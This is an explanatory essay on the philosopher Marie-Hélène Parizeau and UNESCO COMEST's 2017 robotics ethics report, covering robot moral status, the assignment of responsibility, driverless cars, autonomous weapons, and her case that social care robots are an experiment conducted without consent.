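# Marie-Hélène Parizeau and UNESCO COMEST's reports on robotics and AI ethics

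## Parizeau's path from bioethics to UNESCO's ethics commission

Marie-Hélène Parizeau is a Canadian philosopher who teaches at Université Laval in Québec City. She works on environmental ethics and bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. From 2016 to 2019 she chaired the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST, after its French name), a panel of experts that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. During her term, COMEST issued a report on the ethics of robots (2017), and an enlarged working group wrote a preliminary study on the ethics of artificial intelligence (2019). UNESCO's member states later developed an international Recommendation from that study. Parizeau has also written about robots under her own name, going further than the commission did.

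Parizeau turned to robots after about thirty years of work on drug trials, genetic tests, modified crops and nature reserves. She asked many of the same questions about robots that she had asked about these earlier subjects.

### Consent, committees and genes

Parizeau finished a degree in biology in 1980, during a bitter public fight over genetic manipulation, before switching to philosophy. Raphaël Larrère, a research director at the French agricultural research institute Inra, recounts this in his preface to Parizeau's *Biotechnologie, nanotechnologie, écologie* (2010). In her master's thesis she argued that lay people should have a say in where research goes, above all when it involves genetic manipulation. She then wrote a doctoral thesis in Paris, under the philosopher Anne Fagot-Largeault, on free and informed consent in experiments on human beings. It examined clinical trials of ciclosporin,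 a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients with insulin-dependent diabetes. She began teaching at Laval in 1987 and defended the thesis a year later. Under the rule she studied, the first in medical ethics, nobody may experiment on people unless they know what the experiment involves and have freely agreed to it. She later applied this rule outside the hospital in her objection to social robots.

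Back in Québec, she sat on ethics committees and helped write the rules they use. Between 1994 and 1997 she belonged to the working group that updated Canada's guidelines for medical research on human subjects and extended them to the social sciences, the natural sciences and engineering. In *Liminaire*, an editorial for a Laval journal, Parizeau (1998) explains that an ethics committee first checks a project's science, then examines its purpose, balance of risks and benefits, consent procedure, confidentiality and justice.

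The editorial also shows how she argues. A Canadian bill would let police, with a court's authorisation, take blood, hair or cells from the mouth of people linked to certain crimes and identify them by their DNA. Parizeau told a House of Commons committee that the bill would bring two shifts. The state would, for the first time, legally use a technique of human genetics for something other than treatment. And a measure meant for public safety would end up serving the security of the state, which has its own interest in keeping track of citizens and foreigners. She feared for privacy and worried that somebody would misuse the stored samples. She also doubted that the money was well spent while hospitals and schools went short, and that the means were in proportion to the goal. She asked for prudence rather than a ban. Her argument is weakest at the end, where she ties the bill to the history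 of eugenics without explaining how a database of suspects would lead there.

She took a similar position on genetically modified crops. In the magazine interview *La science en quête d'humanité*, Parizeau (2004) said she was convinced that the power to alter a species' genes is of obvious interest to human beings. But she objected that companies had tried to introduce the products without the public noticing. Few studies had looked at the effects on health, the environment or farming, she said, and nobody had asked early enough what the technique was for, who would profit and what could go wrong. By the time people did ask, both sides had become entrenched, and an ordinary citizen could hardly reach an informed judgement.

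She again acknowledged the scientific interest of DNA banks, which collect samples from whole populations. But she thought they could make ethnic categories with no genetic basis look scientific, and she wanted rules on later uses of the samples before the banks were expanded. She attributed part of the problem to how research is funded. In her account, large companies often set researchers' goals, governments support this by tying grants to private interests, and scientists who want to go against the prevailing priorities have to conform to get funding.

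Parizeau said law could not settle all this. She compared law to the floor of a room and ethics to the ceiling, with real life in between. Her idea of bioethics was close to COMEST's role. She saw bioethics first as a place where scientists, companies, politicians and humanities scholars talk to each other, and second as a critical body that thinks scenarios through to the end.

### Technoscience and its ideologies

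Parizeau calls her main target "technoscience". In the 2010 book, the term refers to the growing interdependence of science and technology within a globalised capitalist economy that needs new technology to grow. She describes successive bubbles in computing in the 1990s, biotechnology at the end of that decade, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) at the end of the 2000s. In her account, the United States starts these bubbles, which lets it invent and produce first, and the results include military and economic dominance. If she is right, an ethicist who considers only a device and its user leaves out the economic and military context, which is a large part of the subject.

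The book's central argument concerns scientific ideologies, a term she takes from the French historian of science Georges Canguilhem. Certain ideas about human beings or nature circulate before a new discipline exists. Researchers carry them into the discipline, where for a time they shape its methods and its standards of what counts as scientific. Ordinary scientific work gradually pushes them aside. They then turn up in public debate, where people mistake them for scientific results.

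Parizeau found one example of ideology in genetics, the belief that everything is in the gene. Promoters of the Human Genome Project encouraged this belief when they spoke of reading the great book of life. She also calls two contradictory appeals to nature ideological. Defenders of modified crops say that gene transfer only speeds up what evolution does anyway, while conservation biologists treat natural evolution as valuable in itself and use it as the criterion for protecting an area. Her own sympathies are plainly with conservation.

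Robots first enter her work through nanotechnology. According to a summary by the book's publisher, Éditions Quae, the field grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, which has ties to artificial intelligence and robotics. It brought with it the idea that the cyborg, a hybrid of human and machine, is the next product of a joint evolution of humans and their tools. This idea is a claim about what people ought to become, or at least will accept becoming, and citizens can debate it much more readily if they recognise it as a value judgement than if it is presented to them as a scientific finding.

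Canguilhem studied the past, so he could see which ideas a science had later dropped. Parizeau applies his concept to sciences still in the making, where nobody knows yet which ideas will be dropped, so critics can end up using "ideology" for whatever they dislike. But she asks only for fairly modest tools that bring the values into the open so that the public can discuss them, which they can do without proving that a technology is harmful.

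In one footnote, Parizeau defines "social risks" as the changes a technology brings about in behaviour, customs, the economy or people's freedom. Her examples include devices that work as designed, such as ultrasound. Doctors introduced it to detect malformations in the foetus, but clinics in India illegally use it to find out the sex, and an abortion often follows if the foetus is a girl. In another footnote, on scientific uncertainty, she notes that scientists had rated some risks from mad cow disease and HIV-contaminated blood as practically nil, and catastrophe followed. She thought regulators had learned from this and now assessed new technologies more cautiously.

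Parizeau became interested in the environment between 1995 and 1997, while she was a visiting professor at McGill University in Montréal. According to Larrère, she objected to the way rich countries and large conservation organisations impose parks on tropical countries without regard for the needs of the people living there. From 2004 she worked with a non-governmental organisation on a regional nature park in Lebanon that was meant to both protect wildlife and improve local living conditions. In the 2004 interview she defended sustainable development on the same grounds, arguing that people depend on their environment and may use it within limits that they set with future generations and irreversible damage in mind. She contrasted this view with a modern habit of treating the human being as the only subject and everything else as an object to manipulate. She added that individual good conduct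 would not be enough to change that habit, and that most of the change would have to come from political action.

Since 2003 she has held a Canada Research Chair in bioethics and environmental ethics, which gave her the budget and the freedom to pursue both subjects. Her book series at Laval's university press, "Bioéthique critique", also covers both. She set it up to publish original research in French on how new biomedical techniques affect human beings, how human beings relate to nature, and the political side of ethical questions. Its volumes include one on racism and genetics (2006) and *La société robotisée* (2019), a book on robots edited by Parizeau and Kash.

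### How COMEST works

UNESCO's Executive Board adopted the *Statutes of the COMEST*, the commission's founding rules, in May 1998. COMEST advises UNESCO and decision-makers on the ethics of science and technology, serves as a forum for ideas, watches for early signs of risk, and encourages dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public, but does not regulate. The Director-General of UNESCO appoints its eighteen members for four years, renewable once, from fields that include science, engineering, law, philosophy, religion and politics. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. Representatives of UNESCO's science programmes and of several international bodies sit with them ex officio, including the president of Pugwash, a scientists' organisation concerned with weapons and war.

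Published accounts differ on when Parizeau's chairmanship began. The Dhillon Marty Foundation's *Marie-Helene Parizeau* gives 2015 as the start, while the note on contributors in her own 2019 book gives 2016–2019. UNESCO's documents are consistent with both. The commission elects its President at an ordinary session every two years, and the next session after 2013 was due in 2015. COMEST's *Members of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology* (2014) lists the term of her predecessor, the Malagasy economist Rajaona Andriamananjara, as ending on 31 December 2015. Probably the members elected her in 2015 and she counts her presidency from the start of 2016.

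The commission she took over had been struggling. UNESCO's budget fell by about 35 per cent in 2012, and the following year the Executive Board rated bioethics priority A and the ethics of science and technology priority C. According to an outside consultant's evaluation of the programme, commissioned and published by UNESCO (2017), spending on activities in the ethics of science and technology fell from $881,262 in 2010–11 to $125,100 in 2012–13. The consultant found that early in the decade COMEST's experts were not very active and had trouble producing reports at all. The situation improved once the commission began to meet jointly with the International Bioethics Committee, UNESCO's sister panel for the life sciences.

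COMEST's members, other parts of UNESCO and international organisations propose topics for its reports, as the chemist Leiv Sydnes (2021) explains in *COMEST*. The robotics report grew out of an initiative from Pugwash, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. A working group of members drafts the text between plenary sessions. Since the cuts, UNESCO no longer pays for these groups to meet in Paris, so they work by email and conference call, or persuade a government or an institution to host them. The group sends a near-final draft to the whole commission for comment before the plenary. The bioethics committee and experts inside and outside UNESCO also comment. COMEST adopts the finished report, and the Director-General passes the results on to UNESCO's governing bodies. Some participants in UNESCO's evaluation thought the commission chose its topics without consulting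 member states and national ethics committees often enough.

The reports are therefore collective. A sentence in one of them is not automatically Parizeau's view, even if it sounds like her and she chaired the commission when it adopted the report. Her own position is in the work she signed. *La société robotisée* makes it easy to distinguish her views from the commission's, because she and colleagues from COMEST write there in their own names. Parizeau writes about social robots, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović, then the commission's vice-president, about whether robots have moral status, and the physicist John Finney about the loss of human control over weapons.

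### Reports, Declarations and Recommendations

COMEST can issue a report on its own authority, so publication does not mean that any state has agreed to it. UNESCO's Statutes provide only for the Director-General to transmit the commission's results, and COMEST itself adopted the robotics report. Sydnes overstates the reports' authority by writing that UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, discusses and adopts them.

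A Declaration does need the states, because the General Conference adopts it. It has no legal force, but it sets out principles and norms meant to inspire what states do, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of UNESCO's instruments. UNESCO's climate Declaration required several steps beyond COMEST's work. COMEST had worked on the ethics of climate change for years when, in late 2015, the member states asked the Director-General for a first text of a non-binding declaration. A specially appointed group of experts wrote it, and governments commented in writing and then negotiated at a meeting of their own before it went to the General Conference.

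A Recommendation is not legally binding either, but it proposes specific measures, and the Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as politically and morally obliged to carry them out. In practice, a Recommendation also involves more follow-up than a Declaration. Under the 1974 Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, for instance, UNESCO has to ask governments every four years what they have done, which puts mild pressure on them. UNESCO chose a Recommendation for AI. Apart from the texts on robots and AI, the main texts of Parizeau's term were COMEST's report on water ethics and two 2017 instruments to which the commission contributed, the Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change and the revised Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers.

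### The precautionary principle

In 2005, a decade before Parizeau took the chair, COMEST published an expert group's report on the precautionary principle that matters for the reports on robots and AI (in Spanish, *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio*, 2005). New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces the working definition in English. Under it, if something people do might cause a morally unacceptable harm, and the harm is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", they must act to prevent or reduce it.

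COMEST's version is stronger than the best-known earlier one, in the Rio Declaration of 1992. There, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. In a slide presentation that quotes both texts, Hattingh points out the triple negative in the Rio wording. Rio removes an excuse for delay, while COMEST states a duty to act and does not confine it to the environment. COMEST also makes the duty depend on a moral judgement, since experiments cannot establish which harms are unacceptable.

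Suppose that several studies link a pesticide to nerve damage in farm workers, other studies find nothing, and a firm answer is ten years away. Under COMEST's definition, a government should act now. It could lower the permitted dose, require protective clothing, pay for monitoring or, if the possible damage is severe enough, suspend sales. It could not cite the principle to ban a pesticide based on a rumour, because the harm has to be scientifically plausible. Even when the harm is plausible, a ban is not automatic. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Prudent precaution* (2008), describes precaution as a careful and transparent way of dealing with uncertainty that is fitted to each case and has no predetermined outcome.

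## The 2017 Report on Robotics Ethics

COMEST's interest in robots began with weapons. Pugwash proposed the subject, and COMEST members first discussed it in July 2012. In March 2013, British Pugwash and the University of Birmingham held a workshop on robots in surveillance, policing and warfare. John Finney deputised for Pugwash's president on the commission from 2012 to 2017, according to British Pugwash.

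COMEST widened the subject in September 2015, when it set up a working group on the ethics of robotics in general. The group met in Paris in May 2016 and at Parizeau's university in Québec in March 2017, both times alongside an international workshop. It circulated a draft for comment in June 2017, and COMEST adopted the report on 14 September. The Latvian edition, UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), is more than sixty pages long and covers robots in factories, hospitals, schools, kitchens and dairy farms as well as on battlefields.

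### Moral status and "electronic persons"

A preliminary draft had already made news in 2016 because of one sentence. UNESCO announced the draft under the headline *UNESCO science experts explore robots' rights*, preserved by the Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética. The working group wrote that, depending on how research went, "one should not exclude the possibility of future robots' sentience", or of their having emotions and therefore moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. The final report keeps the sentence almost unchanged, as part of a longer and more cautious argument.

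COMEST considers several grounds on which a robot might have moral status. Some philosophers grant it only to persons, whom they define by their capacity for reason. A robot that performs complex cognitive tasks on its own has a kind of reason, but COMEST finds it counterintuitive to call the robot a person unless it also has traits such as free will, intentions, self-awareness and a sense of its own identity. Utilitarians base moral status on the capacity for pleasure and pain, which humans and many animals have but robots currently do not. Some authors think only organic beings can feel, but researchers are working on artificial emotions, so COMEST leaves the question open.

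Others hold that a robot could gain moral status through its relationships with people. COMEST sees the appeal of this view, since environmental ethicists sometimes defend whole ecosystems on similar grounds. It also warns that people readily attribute human qualities to objects. Soldiers have cried over the destruction of bomb-disposal robots, but their reaction is little evidence that the robots have moral status. But COMEST adds that people also value and protect things that look nothing like humans, such as UNESCO's heritage sites.

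Robots might also upset the usual relation between acting morally and mattering morally. An infant can be wronged even though it cannot do wrong. A robot able to make moral decisions might be able to do wrong, but if it had no feelings, it would be hard to say what would count as wronging it.

In Parizeau and Kash's book, the commission's vice-president, Tomislav Bracanović, begins with theories of moral status, then discusses cognitive robots and "biorobots", COMEST's term for robots that have biological components or are built into living organisms. Biorobots are a difficult case for the view that only organic beings can feel, which excludes machines of metal and silicon but does not clearly exclude those with living tissue.

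Philosophers outside the commission disagree about what would settle the matter. A post from the ROSE project (2016) argues that there is nothing it feels like to be a robot of the kind we know, and that such robots only simulate caring about their survival. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, proposes a behavioural test, under which a robot can have significant moral status if it performs roughly as well as beings that have that status. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, separates pain from nociception, a reflex response to something harmful, and points out that we always have to infer pain in others. Her distinction is a problem for a purely behavioural test, since a manufacturer could build a robot to flinch and cry out so that owners grow attached to it. COMEST's modest claim is compatible with all these positions, but it comes with no method for recognising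 a sentient robot.

COMEST discusses "electronic persons" in the same passage, but they are a separate issue. In 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed considering this status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, with specific rights and obligations, including a duty to make good any damage they caused. The committee passed its report by 17 votes to 2, according to The Christian Institute's *Robots could be given ‘electronic person’ status*. Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* cautioned that the proposal was a draft report, not a bill.

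The full European Parliament explained the reasoning behind the idea in its February 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Existing rules work when someone can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. Under European product law, a victim must prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. But a robot that learns from its own experience might injure someone without having a manufacturing defect, and in a way nobody could have foreseen. The victim could then have nobody to claim against. The Parliament therefore asked whether the law needed a new category for robots.

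The proposal to create electronic persons concerns compensation and does not depend on robots having feelings. The law could make a robot liable for damages whether or not it can suffer. COMEST blurs the difference between legal liability and moral personhood by mentioning the proposal while discussing whether robots are persons in the moral sense. It neither endorses the idea nor rejects it by name, but its later principles leave little role for electronic persons. It says that dignity belongs to human beings and not to machines, and that no robot, however advanced, can bear ethical responsibility, which must rest with the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and state.

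### Who answers for what a robot does

COMEST's framework starts by distinguishing deterministic robots from cognitive ones. A program fixes everything a deterministic robot does, so investigators can in principle reconstruct each of its steps after an accident, though it may be very complex and work with little or no supervision. A cognitive robot uses AI, learns from experience and adjusts its own algorithms. Its makers can estimate its behaviour only statistically, and its actions could be catastrophic outside the conditions in which it learned.

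UNESCO's experts then match the way a decision comes about to the people responsible for it and the rules that should apply:

| How the decision comes about | Who is responsible | Main form of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic robot selects from a fixed set of options by strict criteria | The manufacturer | Law, including technical standards |
| A cognitive robot chooses with some latitude, within a policy that people set beforehand | Designer, manufacturer, seller and user | Codes of practice for engineers and users; the precautionary principle |
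| Human and machine decide together, and the human can take over if serious harm or death threatens | Humans | Morality |

Precaution, the duty to act against plausible but uncertain harm, applies when a robot begins to make its own decisions. COMEST considers it especially important for robots that use deep learning, because nobody can program their decisions in advance. Under this approach, the less the makers can predict a robot's behavior, the more they have to monitor and study it before relying on it.

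The table has two weak points. First, it assigns responsibility for cognitive robots to four parties without saying how to divide blame or financial liability among them, even though COMEST itself describes the "problem of many hands", in which nobody is really responsible if everyone shares responsibility. Second, the last row lists morality as the only regulation for the decisions most likely to kill someone. Elsewhere COMEST clearly wants law to apply to these cases as well, so the table is best read as a rough guide.

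Seven values sit on top of this scheme, and human responsibility runs through all of them.

- **Dignity** means that nobody should confuse a robot with a person, even if it looks human or learns better than humans do.
- **Autonomy** includes the freedom to refuse a robot's supervision. COMEST stretches it to cover people's dependence on each other, on animals and on the environment.
- **Privacy** has to enter at the design stage, because robots collect data through their sensors.
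- **Do no harm** is a line that robots must not cross.
- **Responsibility** stays with humans, who need ways to trace a robot's actions and switch it off.
- **Beneficence**, or doing good, requires asking what a robot is for, and whether somebody is imposing it on people or making it for them and with them.
- **Justice** concerns lost jobs, inequality, discrimination and sexual stereotypes.

Four of these (autonomy, doing no harm, beneficence and justice) are the standard principles of medical ethics, and the European Parliament based its own framework on them. The wide reading of autonomy is more distinctive. It could apply, for example, to milking robots, which COMEST discusses separately under farming. These robots identify each cow, milk her and adjust her feed. Farmers save labour, but they come to know their animals through data, and some cows that refuse the system are sent to slaughter.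 COMEST also recommends that designers consider animal welfare.

The values can conflict, and COMEST does not rank them. For example, a recorder in a car helps establish who caused a crash, but it also tracks the driver. COMEST also cites Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as a valid statement of the duty to do no harm. Under these laws, a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Earlier in the report, however, COMEST relays specialists' view that the laws are too general, can contradict each other and do not work in real life. The European Parliament handled this better by directing the laws at designers, producers and operators, on the grounds that the laws cannot be turned into machine code.

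Robots may change the values people use to judge them. COMEST compares them to the contraceptive pill, which changed sexual morality by weakening the link between sex and reproduction. Care robots might likewise change what people expect from care. If they do, a review before launch cannot permanently settle whether the robots are acceptable, which is one reason COMEST recommends introducing new robots first in small, closely monitored settings.

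### A factory arm and a driverless car

Responsibility is easy to assign for a programmed welding arm. The arm repeats a few movements in a setting that does not change, engineers can reconstruct what it did, and the manufacturer is responsible for it under product law and safety standards. But the table slightly oversimplifies even this case. A safety zone usually keeps people away from the arm, yet UNESCO's experts note that workers still get hurt or killed. They call for more training and a better safety culture, which are largely the employer's job. The table could include the employer only as the "user", whom it mentions only for cognitive robots.

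A driverless car contains both deterministic algorithms and algorithms whose decisions are unpredictable. COMEST wants deterministic ones to handle functions such as protecting the user's privacy, so that existing law can apply to them. For the unpredictable decisions, it suggests something like the insurance schemes that cover natural disasters. This would compensate victims without anyone having to prove fault, and would achieve much of what electronic personhood is meant to achieve without creating a new kind of legal person.

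COMEST makes an exception for decisions that may kill someone. For example, a car might be able to avoid a motorcyclist only by driving into a wall, and its passenger might be more likely to survive that crash than the motorcyclist would be to survive being hit. COMEST says no one can program the moral considerations involved, so the car's autonomy should be limited and the human driver should be responsible. The driver may decide alone, take the car's advice or even leave the decision to the car, but remains responsible in every case.

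COMEST's recommendation was reasonable for a car with someone at the wheel, but it fits badly with a taxi that has only passengers, who may be asleep or may not know how to drive. Holding them responsible for a decision they could not influence would be unfair, even if they are called "users". Responsibility has to move to the company that runs the car, and the recommendation does not provide for that.

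The report quotes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that driverless cars could cut accidents in the United States by 90 per cent. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though this is the company's own comparison. Driverless taxis have also had trouble at construction sites and emergency scenes.

COMEST warned of this kind of trouble, in which a machine behaves strangely in an unusual setting. Its example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot encountered an unexpected combination of lorry and trailer. But if Waymo's comparison is right, a machine can be unpredictable in any single decision and still be safer than a person on average. COMEST wavers on which standard to use. It reports arguments for holding autonomous machines to a higher standard than human drivers, but also says that people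 generally accept robots that make fewer mistakes than humans do.

The car also shows two problems with the division between deterministic and cognitive robots. The division works better for functions than for whole machines, as COMEST's own treatment of the car implies. It also conflates learning on the job with being hard to predict. A company can train a system, freeze it and install the same version in every vehicle. That version no longer learns, and may even give the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, but its makers still cannot foresee what it will do in every street. Responsibility for such a system is less obscure than COMEST feared, because the company chose the version, could test it on a large scale before release, and can withdraw it. In such cases, unpredictability is a reason to demand more of the maker rather than to spread the blame.

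### Weapons that choose their targets

COMEST defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Its first objection is based on international humanitarian law, which requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. They cannot do this by recognising shapes alone, because an armed man may be a fighter or a civilian police officer. A fighter also gains new protections as soon as he is wounded or captured. There is no fixed way to surrender, so programmers cannot specify in advance what it looks like.

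The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander must consider both the people within range of a blast and those who may die later because the attack destroyed infrastructure they depended on. COMEST regards weighing this harm against the military advantage as a subjective judgement that needs a human's knowledge of the context.

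Some roboticists reply that an "ethical governor", a program that holds a weapon to the rules of war, would obey those rules more reliably than a frightened or angry soldier. Soldiers do commit war crimes, so this is a serious argument. COMEST answers that the law often provides guidelines rather than the yes-or-no rules a program requires, and that simplifying them for a machine would be wrong and dangerous. Better software could weaken this objection over time, but COMEST calls such hopes dangerous speculation when the machines kill people. It also argues that, whatever the state of the technology, only a person who can answer for the decision may override another person's right to life. On this view, handing the decision to a machine denies the victim's dignity, even if the machine picks the same target as a lawful commander would.

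There are strategic reasons too. At supersonic and hypersonic speeds, two countries' weapon systems could start a war before anyone had time to react. Neither side would know how the other had programmed its weapons. An enemy could also hack the weapons, or make them unpredictable by damaging a circuit.

Finney's chapter for Parizeau and Kash covers much of the same ground, and its title refers to the ethical implications of the gradual loss of human control. He starts with international conventions and remotely controlled weapons, moves on to autonomous ones, and then considers the authorisation to kill, strategy and personal responsibility. COMEST also describes a gradual loss of control. The pilot of an armed drone may sit thousands of miles away with a view as narrow as looking through a straw, and a signal delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds leaves time for a civilian to walk into the target area.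 Armed drones also make it easier to go to war, because the attacking side risks no soldiers. COMEST therefore asks states to reconsider using them even with a human in charge, as they did with landmines and with chemical and biological weapons.

COMEST's main recommendation on autonomous weapons is that humans keep control over weapon systems and the use of force. It urges states to define what kind and degree of control that means. COMEST also says that using autonomous weapons would break humanitarian law, and asks at one point whether states ought to ban them. The recommendation amounts to a prohibition on using weapons with no human control. It does not clearly forbid developing them, and a government could try to satisfy it with minimal control, such as an operator who has seconds to press a stop button. British Pugwash described the recommendation more strongly than COMEST did, reporting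 it as a complete prohibition on developing and using autonomous weapons.

COMEST recommends that police drones carry no weapons, lethal or otherwise, and that police and security services not use autonomous weapons. It says representatives of the public should write the rules for police drones, and the police should need a warrant, an emergency or specific grounds to expect evidence of a crime before flying one. The report also recommends ethics training for engineers, public debate, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, licences for private drones, and an assessment of each robot's environmental effects from mining to electronic waste. Most of these recommendations leave the details and the cost to governments.

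### Reception

Early notices covered different parts of the report. British Pugwash wrote almost entirely about weapons. The bioethics news site Genethique neutrally summarised the contrast between deterministic and cognitive robots, but used the phrase "transhumanist fiction" in its link to an earlier article on the European Parliament's resolution.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, spoke at a UNESCO session called "Robots: Ethical or Unethical?" soon after the report appeared. In an interview afterwards, the Social Trends Institute's *“Robot Ethics” Is Not an Oxymoron*, he complained that Elon Musk and the transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, were creating a climate of fear and concentrating on science fiction. He wanted more attention paid to problems people would soon face in transport, health care and communication.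 COMEST had taken a similar position, setting aside both transhumanism and its conservative opponents as too abstract to guide decisions about actual robots. Coeckelbergh still listed moral status among the problems he had worked on for ten years, including whether it is wrong to kick a robot.

Coeckelbergh welcomed UNESCO's involvement because the problems are global and because UNESCO listens to the humanities and to people outside the West. He noted that clean water and electricity may matter more than robots in some places, a point COMEST also makes about poorer countries. His main worry was that policy makers and philosophers often propose laws and principles when a technology is already in use, so he wanted ethicists and social scientists to work with companies during development. COMEST recommends a similar approach, called "value sensitive design", which makes ethics part of the design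 process. Coeckelbergh trusted business more than COMEST did, arguing that early attention to ethics is good for companies too. COMEST had noted that robotics was becoming very profitable and that people often treat codes of conduct as an obstacle to research and development.

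## Parizeau's argument that social robots are an experiment without consent

COMEST's 2017 report set out principles for robots. Parizeau was also examining whether anyone had agreed to live with them. She answers that question in a chapter she wrote alone for Parizeau and Kash's *La société robotisée*, a book that grew out of the March 2017 workshop at Laval. The chapter draws on COMEST's report.

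Parizeau begins by describing a robot that advertised a restaurant at Montréal's Trudeau airport. It was humanoid and 120 centimetres tall, with a screen for a chest. It greeted passers-by with a loud "bonjour!", made small talk, showed them pictures of dishes and invited them into the restaurant behind it. Late one afternoon, Parizeau watched it for more than an hour from about five metres away. About a dozen people stopped, mostly men, along with two families. They left after two or three minutes, once they realised what the robot was for, and nobody went to the restaurant. Three children of about four wanted to touch the robot as if it were a toy. When one of them reached out from a father's arms and felt its head, the robot warned in a much less friendly voice that its head was fragile, and father and child walked off.

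This is weak evidence of how robots affect people, since the robot failed to sell a meal. But it called out to people who had not asked for its attention, some of them very young, and Parizeau builds on that. She describes robots as let loose ("lâchés") in society, with workers, patients, pupils and children as guinea pigs in a vast social experiment.

### From the factory to the home

Factories took more than thirty years to adapt to robots. Owners bought them because they were precise and reliable and raised productivity. Parizeau cites sales of 97,000 industrial robots in 2004 and 387,000 in 2017. She grants that robots took over dangerous jobs in foundries and paint shops and helped Germany keep good jobs at home.

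Her worry about the workers comes from Günther Anders, a German philosopher whose *The Obsolescence of Man* appeared in 1956. Anders thought that a worker beside a perfect machine ends up having to imitate it. He used the English phrase "human engineering" for reshaping the worker's body and mind to suit the equipment. He also feared that people might build a world faster than their imagination, emotions and sense of responsibility could follow.

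Parizeau asks whether social robots would do the same to private life. Callers have already learned to give short, unambiguous answers to automated telephone services, and the French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier calls the result "simplified man". This part of the argument is dated, because a robot with a current language model can follow ordinary speech. Sophie Cloutier's chapter in the same book, on robot pets for children, makes a version of the argument that applies better to newer machines, because the problem it describes is a machine that adapts too well. She describes people who become unable to tolerate the strangeness of others and find comfort only in a machine they control.

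Parizeau also asks whether social robots might serve an old aim of cybernetics, to pacify and control human behaviour, and whether this could end in totalitarian politics. She supports the second possibility mainly with science fiction, but her argument that social robots are an experiment without consent doesn't depend on either one.

The book's introduction adds a distinction from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. *Labour* is what people must do repeatedly to stay alive. *Work* produces durable things, such as tables and buildings, that make up a human world. *Action* is what people do together when they start something new. Parizeau and Kash warn that describing a robot as "acting autonomously" confuses a technical process with action in this sense, and that anyone who expects robots to do everything for us should explain what they mean by "do". This is a fair warning about loose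 language, but it is little help in judging care robots, because washing and feeding somebody looks like labour on Arendt's definition, and a machine could take it over without affecting action. Parizeau therefore needs a different reason to object, and she finds it in care ethics, which starts from attention and response to particular people in need.

### Why care is more than a list of tasks

Social robots are now used in hospitals, schools and homes, where people look after each other. In Parizeau's examples, Japanese hospitals test robots that lift patients, and other robots watch for falls or keep old people company. Humanoid robots help teach Japanese primary pupils a second language. She cites studies in which some children thought a robot had feelings or believed whatever it told them.

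The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four parts, which are caring about someone (attention), taking charge of the need (responsibility), giving the care (competence), and receiving it (the person's response). Suppose an old man leaves his lunch untouched. A good carer notices, decides it is up to her to act, finds out that his dentures hurt, deals with them, and checks whether he then eats. A robot that brings the tray and records that it came back full does only a small part of this. Better robots could do more, perhaps even notice that something is wrong. It is harder to see how a robot could take responsibility, and COMEST had already concluded that no robot can.

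Parizeau thinks planners miss this because they treat care like factory work, a series of separate tasks an engineer can program. She calls care robots a technical answer to a social problem. Families used to leave the care of old people to women, willing or not. Many women now have jobs and less time, and the paid work that replaced their help has low wages and little prestige. A society could respond by valuing that work more. She argues that buying robots instead confirms that the human relationship was never worth much. Monique Lanoix makes the point more sharply in her chapter on PARO, a robot baby seal for people with dementia. If the seal provides the comfort, the care assistant is left with the bodily chores and becomes a robot.

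This is also why Parizeau does not accept that comparing costs and benefits is enough. If a care home replaced evening staff visits with a robot, and both falls and costs went down, an analyst would count two gains. Loneliness would count only if somebody had measured it, and the residents' agreement might not be considered at all. Parizeau says the issue is one of principle, about the kind of humanity people want to encourage for themselves, their children and future generations. Still, much of her case rests on consequences. She fears that people will lose autonomy and that responsibility for others will become diluted, and either prediction could turn out wrong. Her position is best read as claiming that good results are necessary but not enough.

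She reduces the ethics of robots to five questions:

- What are they useful for, and to whom?
- Are they real social progress or a gadget? (Her example of progress is a hearing aid, which lets an old person hear clearly and so be with others again.)
- What are the limits and purposes of interaction between humans and robots?
- How should society protect people, especially children and the old, from interactions they neither sought nor agreed to?
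- How can people use robots and still value human relationships, so that nobody is treated as a functional machine?

### What a proper trial would involve

Parizeau then argues that, before a social robot goes on sale, independent researchers should have to show that it does not harm relationships and is useful for therapy, care or teaching. They should also assess its social and environmental effects. COMEST had not made this demand in this form. Her model is biomedical research, which has had ethical rules since the 1970s. She regards Canada's rules on consent, privacy, fairness and committee review as a minimum for robotics. Her doctoral work on consent in drug trials explains why she turns to them.

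A trial of PARO, the robotic seal, for example, would need a comparison group. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, list the usual options: ordinary care, another activity of the same length, a switched-off robot or soft toy, or a waiting list. Comparing PARO with ordinary care would show whether an hour with the seal is better than no extra hour, while comparing it with a soft toy would show whether the robotics add anything. The most informative comparison for Parizeau's purposes would be with an hour spent with a person.

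Researchers would have to measure more than agitation and depression. To find out whether PARO harms relationships, they would have to record how much time staff and relatives spend with each resident, and keep recording it after the novelty had worn off.

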